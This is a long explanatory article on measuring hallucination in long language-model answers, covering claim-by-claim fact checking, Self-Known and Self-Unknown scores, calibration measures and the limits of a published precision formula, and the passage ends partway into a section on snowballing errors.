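# Self-known and self-unknown facts in long answers from language models, and what they reveal about hallucination

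## What does it mean for a model to know a claim it has written?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to write biographies, explain diseases and summarise the history of a town, and the answers often mix correct and incorrect statements in the same confident tone. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

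Language models can recognize some of their hallucinations as false when asked about them in a new conversation. If most hallucinations were like this, a model could catch many of its own errors by checking its claims one at a time, without an outside source. If few are, a person or another system has to check them. To find out, we need a way to count the true and false statements in a long answer, and a definition of "know" that an experiment can test.

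### Why one answer holds both true and false statements

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a huge amount of text well. To write, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Unless the model can search the web, getting an actor's birthplace right depends on information stored in the parameters during training. The parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, cites earlier measurements of roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. It also cites work that traced individual facts to the network's feed-forward layers, which behave like a lookup table of keys and values.

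How often a fact turned up in training matters as well as the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated checker compared nearly 9,000 of the resulting references with library databases. For 16 models of known size they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

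where P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The Greek letters α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation in quality. Smith and colleagues suggest that a fact comes back when its trace, which repetition strengthens, rises above the interference from everything else packed into the same parameters. Their data fit that account without ruling out others.

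Some facts in a biography appear much more often in training text than others. An actor's nationality may appear in hundreds of documents and the year of a stage debut in only one. Some facts, such as birthdays, also follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after the first stage of training should be at least as large as the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Such a hallucination, whose arbitrary content changes when the model answers again, is called a confabulation. Kalai and colleagues argue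 that hallucinations persist because of later training and testing, since most benchmarks give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that 40% of the individual sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported pieces of information. Each sentence contained 4.4 pieces on average. Accuracy fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest.

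### Checking a biography claim by claim

Giving one verdict on a whole answer, or even on a whole sentence, therefore loses most of the information. The usual unit is the atomic claim, a short statement containing one piece of information. For example, PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine attached, wrote a sentence for Min and colleagues that gave 25 November 2023 as the day the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. Checking that sentence takes four steps.

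1. Split the text. The sentence yields two claims: Teixeira became an American citizen, and he did so on 25 November 2023.
2. Find evidence for each claim. Min and colleagues used English Wikipedia, where Teixeira becomes a citizen in November 2020.
3. Label each claim. The citizenship is supported and the date is unsupported.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The result is the factual precision of the text, in this case 1/2.

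A language model now usually splits answers into claims, and does it well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 claims from 15 answers with the original text and found one that misreported it. Another 13 made no sense on their own, which is a problem because nobody can check "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film.

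Min and colleagues first ran the procedure by hand, on biographies of 183 people. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. These averages exclude cases where the model declined to write a biography, but they count irrelevant claims as failures. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the total was supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise its precision to about 65%.

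"Supported" is a deliberately weaker word than "true", because Min and colleagues define support relative to a source that readers trust. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source plainly backs it, and as unsupported otherwise. Unsupported claims include both refuted claims and claims that nobody could settle. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people judge 320 claims against search results. The judges found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and the evidence inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Nearly all the unsupported claims in that sample were therefore unconfirmed rather than shown to be false.

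### From human checkers to automatic ones

Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. Their method, FActScore, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and has a language model judge whether the claim is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in these overall scores.

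In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims with Google instead of Wikipedia. It splits the answer into claims, rewrites each to stand alone, discards those it rates as irrelevant, sends five search queries for each remaining claim and has a language model judge the results. Song and colleagues found that the splitting produced items such as "3.2 is a number" and several overlapping claims about one museum, and that the relevance filter removed claims worth checking. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

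Both SAFE and VeriScore also deal with a weakness of factual precision, which is that it rewards saying little. One safe sentence scores 100%. Their remedy is a number K of supported claims that a complete answer ought to contain. With S supported claims out of N,

precision = S/N, recall = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and F1@K is 0 when S is 0. An answer with 30 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60. If K is 24, its recall is 0.75 and its F1@K is 0.67. In the SAFE results that *HalluLens* (2025) summarises, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 once K was 64. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at that length and 66.4 when K rose to 178.

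F1@K depends on how K is chosen. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that all tested models produce on a type of task. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checking model, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Amatya, Setty and colleagues found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that changing the group of models used to compute the median could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Factual precision doesn't depend on K, so it is the simpler measure when the question is which claims are wrong.

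To test how far automatic factuality labels can be trusted, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three automatic evaluators with human judges. Three people judged 786 claims from biographies, using the whole internet, and their majority verdict served as the point of comparison. One of the evaluators was the team's own, BAFE, which first checks claims against a Wikipedia page and then searches Google only for the claims that fail that check.

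| Evaluator | Evidence | Agreement with human majority | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google, five queries per claim | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google query | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's low figure comes mostly from checking claims against only the page about the biography's subject. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marks "*The Devil's Advocate* was directed by Taylor Hackford" as unsupported because Flaherty's page does not mention the director, although the film's page does. The human judges could look anywhere, so the test favors evaluators that search widely. The test also covers only biographies.

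Later evidence suggests that the remaining mistakes also tend to be true claims labelled "unsupported". Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand and found that VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. On claims where both annotators had agreed from the start, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Switching the evidence from web search to the subject's Wikipedia page lowered the measured precision of biographies by about 20 points. Claims labelled "unsupported" therefore include a fair number of true ones, which affects every measure of self-knowledge that relies on these labels.

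### Three senses of "the model knows"

Even when a claim is correctly labeled false, the model that wrote it may have known the right answer. "Know" can mean at least three things here, which experiments can separate. A model can state the fact when asked. It can endorse the fact when someone states it and asks whether it is correct. Or its internal activity, the numbers the network computes while it reads the text, can encode the fact regardless of what the model then writes. Researchers look for this third kind of knowledge with a probe, a small classifier they train on the internal activity to predict whether a statement is true.

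*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured all three on the same questions. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses". When the researchers proposed "Volvo Buses" and asked whether it was correct, the model gave "True" a probability of 0.980, but it gave "True" the same probability for "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

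Gekhman and colleagues compare these senses of knowing by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and counting how often the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs, of which stating ranked three correctly, endorsing five, and the probe all eight. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's share of correctly ranked pairs was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best share from the model's visible output.

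Probes need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest models do not provide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead tests stored knowledge using only the model's answers. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four questions about it without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (what did this band do, and which band did this). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, yet without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. So a false sentence in a biography is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

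Endorsement on request is the easiest sense of "know" to apply to a finished answer, because it requires only the text and the model. But a model can recognise an error without knowing the truth. For example, it might reject a wrong birth year because the year doesn't fit the rest of a person's career, yet be unable to give a better one.

### Self-known and self-unknown facts

A self-known fact is a claim that the model endorses when asked about it separately, whether or not the claim is true. A self-unknown fact is a claim that the model rejects or declines to confirm. The word "fact" is unfortunate, since a self-known fact can be false, but it has stuck. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, attached two percentages to the idea:

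- The Self-Known score is the percentage of supported claims in a model's own answer that the model judges correct.
- The Self-Unknown score is the percentage of unsupported claims in that answer that the model judges incorrect.

A Self-Unknown score of 90% means that the model recognises 90% of its errors when it sees them again, although the name suggests a model that is ignorant of nearly everything. A high score is therefore good, at least when the Self-Known score is high too.

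Suppose a model writes an answer with 100 claims, 60 of which are supported, so its factual precision is 60%. Someone then asks the model about each claim.

| | Model endorses (self-known) | Model rejects (self-unknown) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Unsupported | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The Self-Known score is 48/60, or 80%, and the Self-Unknown score is 28/40, or 70%. The model rejects 40 claims, of which 28 (70%) are errors, and endorses 60, of which 12 (20%) are errors.

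The two 70% figures match only by coincidence. The share of errors that the model rejects comes from the bottom row and is always the Self-Unknown score. The share of rejected claims that are errors comes from the middle column and depends on both scores and on how accurate the text was to begin with. If both scores stay the same but 90 of the 100 claims are supported, the model rejects 18 supported claims and 7 unsupported ones. Errors then make up 28% of the claims it rejects and 4% of those it endorses. They are still seven times as common among the rejected claims, but deleting everything the model rejected would mostly remove true statements.

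When do errors concentrate among rejected claims at all? Write p for factual precision, k for the Self-Known score and u for the Self-Unknown score, all as fractions between 0 and 1. Before anyone asks the model anything, the odds that a claim is an error are (1 − p)/p. The model rejects a fraction u of the unsupported claims and a fraction 1 − k of the supported ones, so the odds become

among rejected claims: (1 − p)/p × u/(1 − k)

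among endorsed claims: (1 − p)/p × (1 − u)/k

Rejection raises the odds of error exactly when u is larger than 1 − k, that is, when k + u is larger than 1. Endorsement then lowers the odds, because (1 − u)/k is smaller than 1. The error rate is therefore higher among rejected claims than among endorsed ones exactly when the two scores sum to more than 100%. This holds at any level of precision, as long as the text contains both correct and incorrect claims. In the table, the scores sum to 150%, and the odds of error are 40 to 60 overall, 28 to 12 among rejected claims and 12 to 48 among endorsed ones.

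Neither score means much without the other. A model that rejects every claim has a Self-Unknown score of 100% and a Self-Known score of 0%. One that rejects 30% of claims at random has scores of 30% and 70%. Both pairs sum to 100%, and the verdicts carry no information in either case. Models can also accept claims too readily. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the claims in ChatGPT's biographies without any evidence, and it accepted 90.1% of them, while human annotators found support for 58.3%. Even if it accepted every supported claim, it must also have accepted about three quarters of the unsupported ones, so its Self-Unknown score in that setting was at most roughly 24%.

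### When the model gives a probability

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the model is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct, which it calls P(True).

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, taking the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averaging the gaps. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn supported claim has a higher score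 than a randomly drawn unsupported one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUC, or the reverse. A model that assigns 60% to each of the 100 claims in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of them are supported, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. A model that assigns 99% to each supported claim and 98% to each unsupported one has an AUC of 1 but very poor calibration. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), combines the two qualities, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.38, so the first does better even though it cannot tell any claim from any other. The second is far more useful for deciding which claims to cut, provided someone finds the right threshold. The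 Volvo probe also depends on the threshold. Its score for the right answer, "Volvo Buses", was the highest on the list but only 0.465, so a rule that accepts only scores above 0.5 would have rejected it.

A yes-or-no judgment also has an AUC, equal to the average of the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores. For the table, it is 0.75. The AUC is above 0.5 exactly when the two scores sum to more than 100%.

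An AUC over the claims of a biography still differs from Gekhman and colleagues' pairwise count, which only compares rival answers to the same question. They caution that a method can classify separate statements well by picking up the model's uncertainty, even with little knowledge of the facts. A score could reach a high AUC on a biography by rating claims about nationality above claims about dates, and still fail to rate the right date above a wrong one.

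## What did the study that introduced Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores find?

Tu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research posted their study in November 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on uncertainty in language models a year later. They asked whether a model recognises its own true claims as true and its own false claims as false, and whether it spots errors better when they come late in an answer. They found that accuracy falls over the course of a biography, and that even strong models recognise only about half of their own true claims as true. They also derived a formula that predicts factual precision from the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores. The formula fits their data closely, but it would fit just as well for a model with no self-knowledge.

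### Errors become more common toward the end of a biography

The human-labelled data come from Min and colleagues. The Salesforce team describes them as 183 ChatGPT biographies, but ChatGPT declined to write about 14.2% of the people, which leaves about 157 biographies. At 34.7 claims per biography, there are roughly 5,400 claims, and a person marked each one as supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

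To find out where in the text the errors occur, Tu and colleagues computed the fraction of each sentence's claims that had each label. They gave each sentence a relative position, so the third sentence of six is at 50%. They then grouped the sentences into five bands, each covering a fifth of the text, and averaged the fractions within each band, so a sentence with two claims counts as much as one with eight.

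Later sentences had more unsupported claims, both in number and as a share of all claims. PerplexityAI showed a similar pattern despite its search engine. Min and colleagues had already reported the same decline in accuracy in 2023 for all three systems they studied. The Salesforce team wanted to know whether the model's self-knowledge declines along with its accuracy.

### Three ways to ask about a claim

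They put each claim back to ChatGPT in three formats, none of which included the original biography.

- **Plain statement.** The prompt names the person, gives the claim and asks whether it is true or false according to the model's knowledge.
- **Proposed answer.** GPT-4 first turns the claim into a question and an answer. "Lanny Flaherty is an American" becomes "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" with the answer "American". ChatGPT then chooses between "True" and "False" for the proposed answer.
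- **Proposed answer with "None of the above".** The prompt is the same, with "None of the above" as a third choice.

The plain statement and the two-option question gave similar Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores. Adding "None of the above" as a third option changed the results. Tu and colleagues measured the change with a flip rate, which counts claims that ChatGPT judged correct when it had two options but not when it had three. Many supported claims flipped, more of them late in the biography, but almost no unsupported claims did.

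They interpret this as the model reconsidering its answer. When it can only choose "True" or "False", it may choose "True" for a claim it is unsure of, and the third option lets it express that doubt. On this reading, if the model's answer to a true claim changes, the model never firmly knew the claim. They used the three-option format in all their later experiments, but say better methods are worth looking for.

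### Does "None of the above" improve the measurement?

A less favorable interpretation is also possible. Suppose a model judges 100 claims, 60 of them supported, and the extra option makes it stop endorsing ten of the supported claims and none of the unsupported ones. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the flips.

| | Two options | With "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
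| Supported claims endorsed | 54 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Unsupported claims endorsed | 16 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Self-Known score | 90% | 73% |
| Self-Unknown score | 60% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Errors among rejected claims | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The model has become more cautious and worse at telling true claims from false ones. Whenever the Self-Known score falls and the Self-Unknown score doesn't change, the AUC of the verdicts falls by half as much as the Self-Known score.

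If the third option mainly removed lucky guesses on true claims, it should also remove "True" guesses on false claims, because a model that is guessing will answer "True" to both. A model that had already rejected nearly all its false claims would have almost no such answers left to change, but that is unlikely for ChatGPT. It accepted 90.1% of the claims in biographies it had written when Min and colleagues asked about them without providing evidence.

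The wording is another possible explanation. A proposed answer is either true or false, so it is unclear what "None of the above" means as a third option. The model might choose it because it doesn't know, because the question is vague, or because the answer is correct but incomplete. Min and colleagues had a problem with vague questions when they used a model to turn claims into questions. "Samuel Oboh is an architect" became "What is Samuel Oboh's job?", and the answer was "Vice President". Both jobs are correct, but because they didn't match, the method marked a true claim as unsupported. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* gives the example of Katherine Ryan, who is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. A well-informed model could reasonably hesitate if asked for her profession and offered "actor". An "I don't know" option would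 have separated ignorance from this kind of hesitation.

Models also handle "None of the above" badly in ordinary multiple-choice tests. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer with it and saw accuracy and calibration fall, because even their 52-billion-parameter model avoided the option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that special training raised accuracy on such questions to only 57.7%, well below the models' usual level. These tests show that the option itself affects how models answer. They don't directly explain ChatGPT's flips, because they placed the option among rival answers instead of beside "True" and "False", and the bias Kadavath and colleagues saw was toward choosing it too rarely.

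A model's verdict can change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept 99 short answers fixed and asked two models for their confidence in several equivalent ways. The wording alone moved the confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Rewording may have caused some of ChatGPT's flips, but it alone would not explain why they fell almost entirely on true claims.

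### Six more models

Tu and colleagues then examined OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large. All six date from 2023 or 2024. The GPT-4 answers may be among the oldest, since their average length (60.8 claims) and refusal rate (12%) match those Min and colleagues published in May 2023.

For each model, the team collected answers about 500 people, removed the refusals and sampled 100 of the remaining biographies. An automatic version of FActScore split the biographies into claims and labelled them, and each model judged its own claims. On the human-labelled biographies, the automatic claim counts came within one of the human counts. The automatic precision figures matched the human ones well for the two OpenAI models and less well for PerplexityAI.

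Matching averages do little to show that the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores are reliable, because both scores depend on the label of every claim. Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore with human judges claim by claim and found that they agreed on only 70% of claims. Human labels can also be wrong when Wikipedia is the only evidence. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence on 30 claims about little-known people that their annotators had marked unsupported, and found support for 3 of them.

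True claims labelled "unsupported" can make a model look worse at recognising errors than it is. Suppose 10 of 40 claims labelled "unsupported" are really true. A model that rejects 24 of the 30 real errors and 2 of the 10 true claims gets a Self-Unknown score of 26/40, or 65%, although it rejected 80% of the real errors.

Precision was highest at the start of the biography for these models too. The study plots the scores without giving their values, but it puts the strong models' Self-Known score at about 50% and describes their Self-Unknown scores as "notably above zero". The verdicts carry information only if the two scores sum to more than 100%, so a model that endorses half of its true claims must reject more than half of its false ones. The Self-Unknown scores should therefore be compared with about 50% rather than zero.

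For Mixtral and Mistral Large, precision hardly changed with position in the text, but the number of unsupported claims per sentence rose considerably. Both can happen if later sentences contain more claims. A sentence with two errors in eight claims has the same precision as a sentence with one error in four, but twice as many errors. Several models' Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores also stayed fairly level across the text, so a declining ability to judge claims is a poor explanation for their extra errors near the end. Tu and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of writing long text.

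### Refusals distort the comparison between models

The filter that removed refusals searched for phrases such as "I do not have" and "Please clarify". It removed 42.0% of Claude 3 Opus's answers and 0.4% of Mixtral's. The two models were therefore scored on different sets of people, and one set was probably harder than the other, because models tend to refuse when they have little information about someone.

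Declining to write about obscure people can greatly raise a model's average precision. Suppose two models have identical knowledge, and their biographies would be 80% accurate for 290 well-known people and 30% accurate for 210 obscure ones. The model that writes about all 500 people has an average precision of 59%, while the model that declines the 210 obscure ones (42% of the total) has an average precision of 80%.

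Refusing could also lower a model's Self-Unknown score. If a model declines to write about people it knows little about, it avoids the errors it would most easily have recognised, and the errors left in its other biographies may be harder to spot. The model would then score lower because it had correctly judged how little it knew before writing. Comparing models only on people they all wrote about would remove most of the problem. Min and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution, reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to the precision.

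Each model also judged only its own writing, so a difference in Self-Unknown scores could come from how well the models judge or from the kind of errors they made. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separated the two by having six models check their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. If the same holds for biographies, a model's Self-Unknown score understates how well it would check text it didn't write.

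### Giving the model Wikipedia passages

To test whether the models lacked the facts, Tu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the biographies again, this time giving them relevant passages of up to 256 tokens from English Wikipedia. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims, but they still made more of them toward the end of the text.

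One published example is Gemini's biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, a Los Angeles journalist. The passages covered her birth, education, career, awards and death. Gemini reported most of this correctly but ended by saying that her legacy "continues to inspire aspiring journalists and advocates alike", which nothing in the passages supports. Closing remarks like this could add unsupported claims to the end of an answer even when the model has every fact it needs. The example is also annotated to show unsupported claims that the automatic tool missed.

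With retrieval, Gemini's Self-Known score dropped and its Self-Unknown score rose, even though its text became more accurate. The team attributes this to Gemini copying facts it didn't know from the retrieved passages and later judging them false. So a claim can be self-unknown because the model has only just taken it from a reliable source. Using self-judgment to filter the answers of a model with search access therefore risks deleting some of the best-sourced claims.

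### The formula and the assumption behind it

Let p, k and u again stand for factual precision, the Self-Known score and the Self-Unknown score, and let a be the share of all claims that the model endorses. The endorsed claims consist of the supported claims it accepts and the unsupported claims it accepts, so

a = k p + (1 − u)(1 − p)

This is always true. Tu and colleagues in effect add the assumption that a = p, meaning that the share of claims judged correct equals the share that are correct. Putting p in place of a and rearranging gives

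p (1 − k) = (1 − u)(1 − p)

p = (1 − u) / (2 − u − k)

The left side of the upper line is the share of claims that are true and rejected, and the right side is the share that are false and accepted. The formula therefore holds only when the two kinds of mistake are equally common. They are equally common in the opening section's example of 100 claims, where the model rejects 12 true claims and accepts 12 false ones.

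Tu and colleagues use a longer derivation. They start from the probability that an output is correct and assume that the model is about equally likely to generate the correct and the incorrect parts, so the generation probabilities cancel. Their most important assumption, stated in a footnote, is that the model is not overconfident and that its confidence roughly equals its precision.

ChatGPT was badly overconfident when Min and colleagues asked it "True or False?" about claims in biographies it had written. Its F1 score for finding unsupported claims was 25.4% (F1 combines the share of rejected claims that are errors with the share of errors that the model rejects). That score and the 90.1% acceptance rate imply a Self-Known score of roughly 94% and a Self-Unknown score of roughly 16%. The formula gives a precision above 90% for the biographies when applied to those two scores, compared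 with 58.3% by human count.

Yet Tu and colleagues found a close match between the formula and the human labels in all five position bands. They tested it on ChatGPT with the "None of the above" option, which may have produced the match. In the invented table above, the formula gives a precision of 80% with two options and 60%, the correct value, with three. The third option makes the model's verdicts less useful, but it also reduces the number of claims the model endorses from 70 to 60, which is enough to correct the formula's estimate.

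### Judges that break the formula

A judge that ignores the claims and answers "True" at random, at a rate equal to the precision of the text, would fit the formula perfectly at every level of precision, even though its AUC would be 0.5. For example, if 70% of the claims are supported, it endorses 70% of the true ones and rejects 30% of the false ones, so the formula gives 0.7 / (2 − 0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7. A close fit therefore shows only that the model's overall rate of endorsement matches the precision of the text. For ChatGPT, that means it endorsed fewer claims in the parts of the biography where fewer were true. This is a kind of calibration, but a model can have it without being able to tell true claims from false ones.

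The formula can fail when the judge is very good. If the two scores are equal and below 100%, it gives 50% whatever the real precision is. Two scores of 90%, for example, give 0.1 / 0.2 = 50%. In a text of 1,000 claims, 950 of them supported, a judge with those scores rejects 95 true claims and accepts 5 false ones. The two kinds of mistake are far from equal, and the estimate is 45 percentage points too low. If both scores are 100%, the formula becomes 0/0.

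Someone who wants to recover precision from imperfect verdicts can do so, but needs the endorsement rate as well as the two scores. Solving the first equation for p without any assumption about a gives

p = (a + u − 1) / (k + u − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade answers. In the 1,000-claim example, the judge accepts 860 claims, and the estimator gives (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 95%, which matches the true share.

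For the random judge, k + u = 1 and the estimator has no solution, as it should. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the estimate is very unstable, because its variance grows with 1/(k + u − 1)² (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If the two scores sum to 110%, an error of one percentage point in the endorsement rate shifts the estimated precision by ten points. According to the same paper, using one set of scores to correct all models can also bias comparisons between them.

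Both formulas require labelled claims. To compute a Self-Known score, someone has to find out which claims are supported, and can then calculate the precision of those claims by counting the supported ones. The estimator becomes useful when k and u are measured on a small labelled sample and applied to a much larger unlabelled text of the same kind.

### Why a high Self-Unknown score doesn't lower accuracy

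The study's abstract reports that higher Self-Known scores go with better factuality and higher Self-Unknown scores with worse factuality. This doesn't show that a model that recognises its errors writes less accurately, because the random judge produces the same correlation. For a text that is 80% accurate, the judge's Self-Known score is 80% and its Self-Unknown score is 20%. For a text that is 40% accurate, the scores are 40% and 60%. The scores change only because the judge answers "False" more often when more claims are false.

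A real model may behave similarly when it writes about obscure people, because it makes more mistakes about them and is also less confident about everything it is asked. Obscurity would then lower precision and the Self-Known score and raise the Self-Unknown score, without any of the three causing the others.

Suppose replacing the judge with a better one raises a finished biography's Self-Unknown score from 20% to 60%. The formula now gives a lower precision, but the text hasn't changed, so its actual precision is the same. Precision would go up if someone used the better verdicts to delete claims.

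In the retrieval experiment by Tu and colleagues, Gemini's Self-Known score fell and its Self-Unknown score rose. According to the formula, both changes should lower precision, but precision improved because the retrieved passages changed what Gemini wrote without changing the answers it gave when questioned.

Tu and colleagues warn that a Self-Known score of 100% and a Self-Unknown score of 0% are necessary but not sufficient for perfect factuality, even though they would give 100% precision in the formula. They are right that these scores aren't sufficient, since a model that answers "True" to everything would get them too. But the scores aren't necessary either. A model can write only true claims and still reject a few of them when asked, which would put its Self-Known score below 100%. Its Self-Unknown score would be undefined because the text contains no false claims.

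A comparison with an uninformed judge would have exposed the problem. To score how well models predict their own behaviour, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports how much a model improves on the best "dummy predictor", which answers without looking at the individual case. On one of its tasks, always giving the same answer would get a raw score of 0.95. The equivalent check for Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores is whether they sum to more than 100%, and by how much.

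### What later models have shown

The closest later tests use different prompts and measures, so they are not strict replications. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested how well two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, could identify their own hallucinations. The larger model did substantially better, but both did much worse on long answers than on short trivia answers, so encouraging results from short questions may not carry over to biographies.

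Meyer and colleagues ran a small test with DeepSeek Flash on 20 people from the FActScore list. The model wrote five claims about each person and gave its confidence in each one as it wrote, instead of judging them separately afterwards. Of the 100 claims, Wikipedia supported 83, contradicted 5 and left 12 undecided. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. Confidence separated the two groups much better than chance, with an AUC of 0.884, but this result is based on only five contradicted claims, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90. Asking for only five claims per person probably limited the model to the facts it was most likely to get right.

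An automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 5, first marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts after reading the evidence themselves. A Self-Unknown score computed from the original 20 would mostly have measured how often DeepSeek rejects claims that nobody had shown to be false.

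## Do errors fall mainly on facts the model cannot confirm?

This is partly true. When a model judges its own claims one at a time, the claims it rejects are usually wrong more often than those it endorses, but in some tests it still endorses most of its errors.

"Mainly" could mean that the error rate is higher among claims the model rejects than among those it endorses, which is true whenever the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores sum to more than 100%. It could also mean that most errors are among the rejected claims, which is true only if the Self-Unknown score is above 50%. A model with a Self-Known score of 90% and a Self-Unknown score of 30% meets the first condition but not the second, because it endorses 70% of its errors.

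Results differ so much between tests partly because false claims arise in different ways, and a separate question catches only some of them.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | What the model has stored | What it does when asked about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Caught guess | Not the right fact | Rejects the claim or declines to confirm it |
| Endorsed guess | Not the right fact | Endorses the claim |
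| False belief | A falsehood learned from its training text | Endorses the claim |
| Slip | The right fact, which it can give elsewhere | Often rejects the claim |

Guesses and slips raise the Self-Unknown score when the model later rejects them. Guesses that it endorses lower the score, as do false beliefs. The score alone isn't enough to tell which kinds of error a model makes. If a model rejects a birth year it wrote earlier, the year may have been a guess or a slip, and someone has to ask the model for the right year to find out which. If it endorses a wrong year, having it write the biography again may help to tell a guess from a false belief, since a guess is more likely to change.

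### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, set out to provoke errors that a model would reject if it saw them alone. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Did a US senator ever represent this state and attend this college? (None did.)
- Given a list of twelve one-way flights, can you get from this city to that one? (You never could.)

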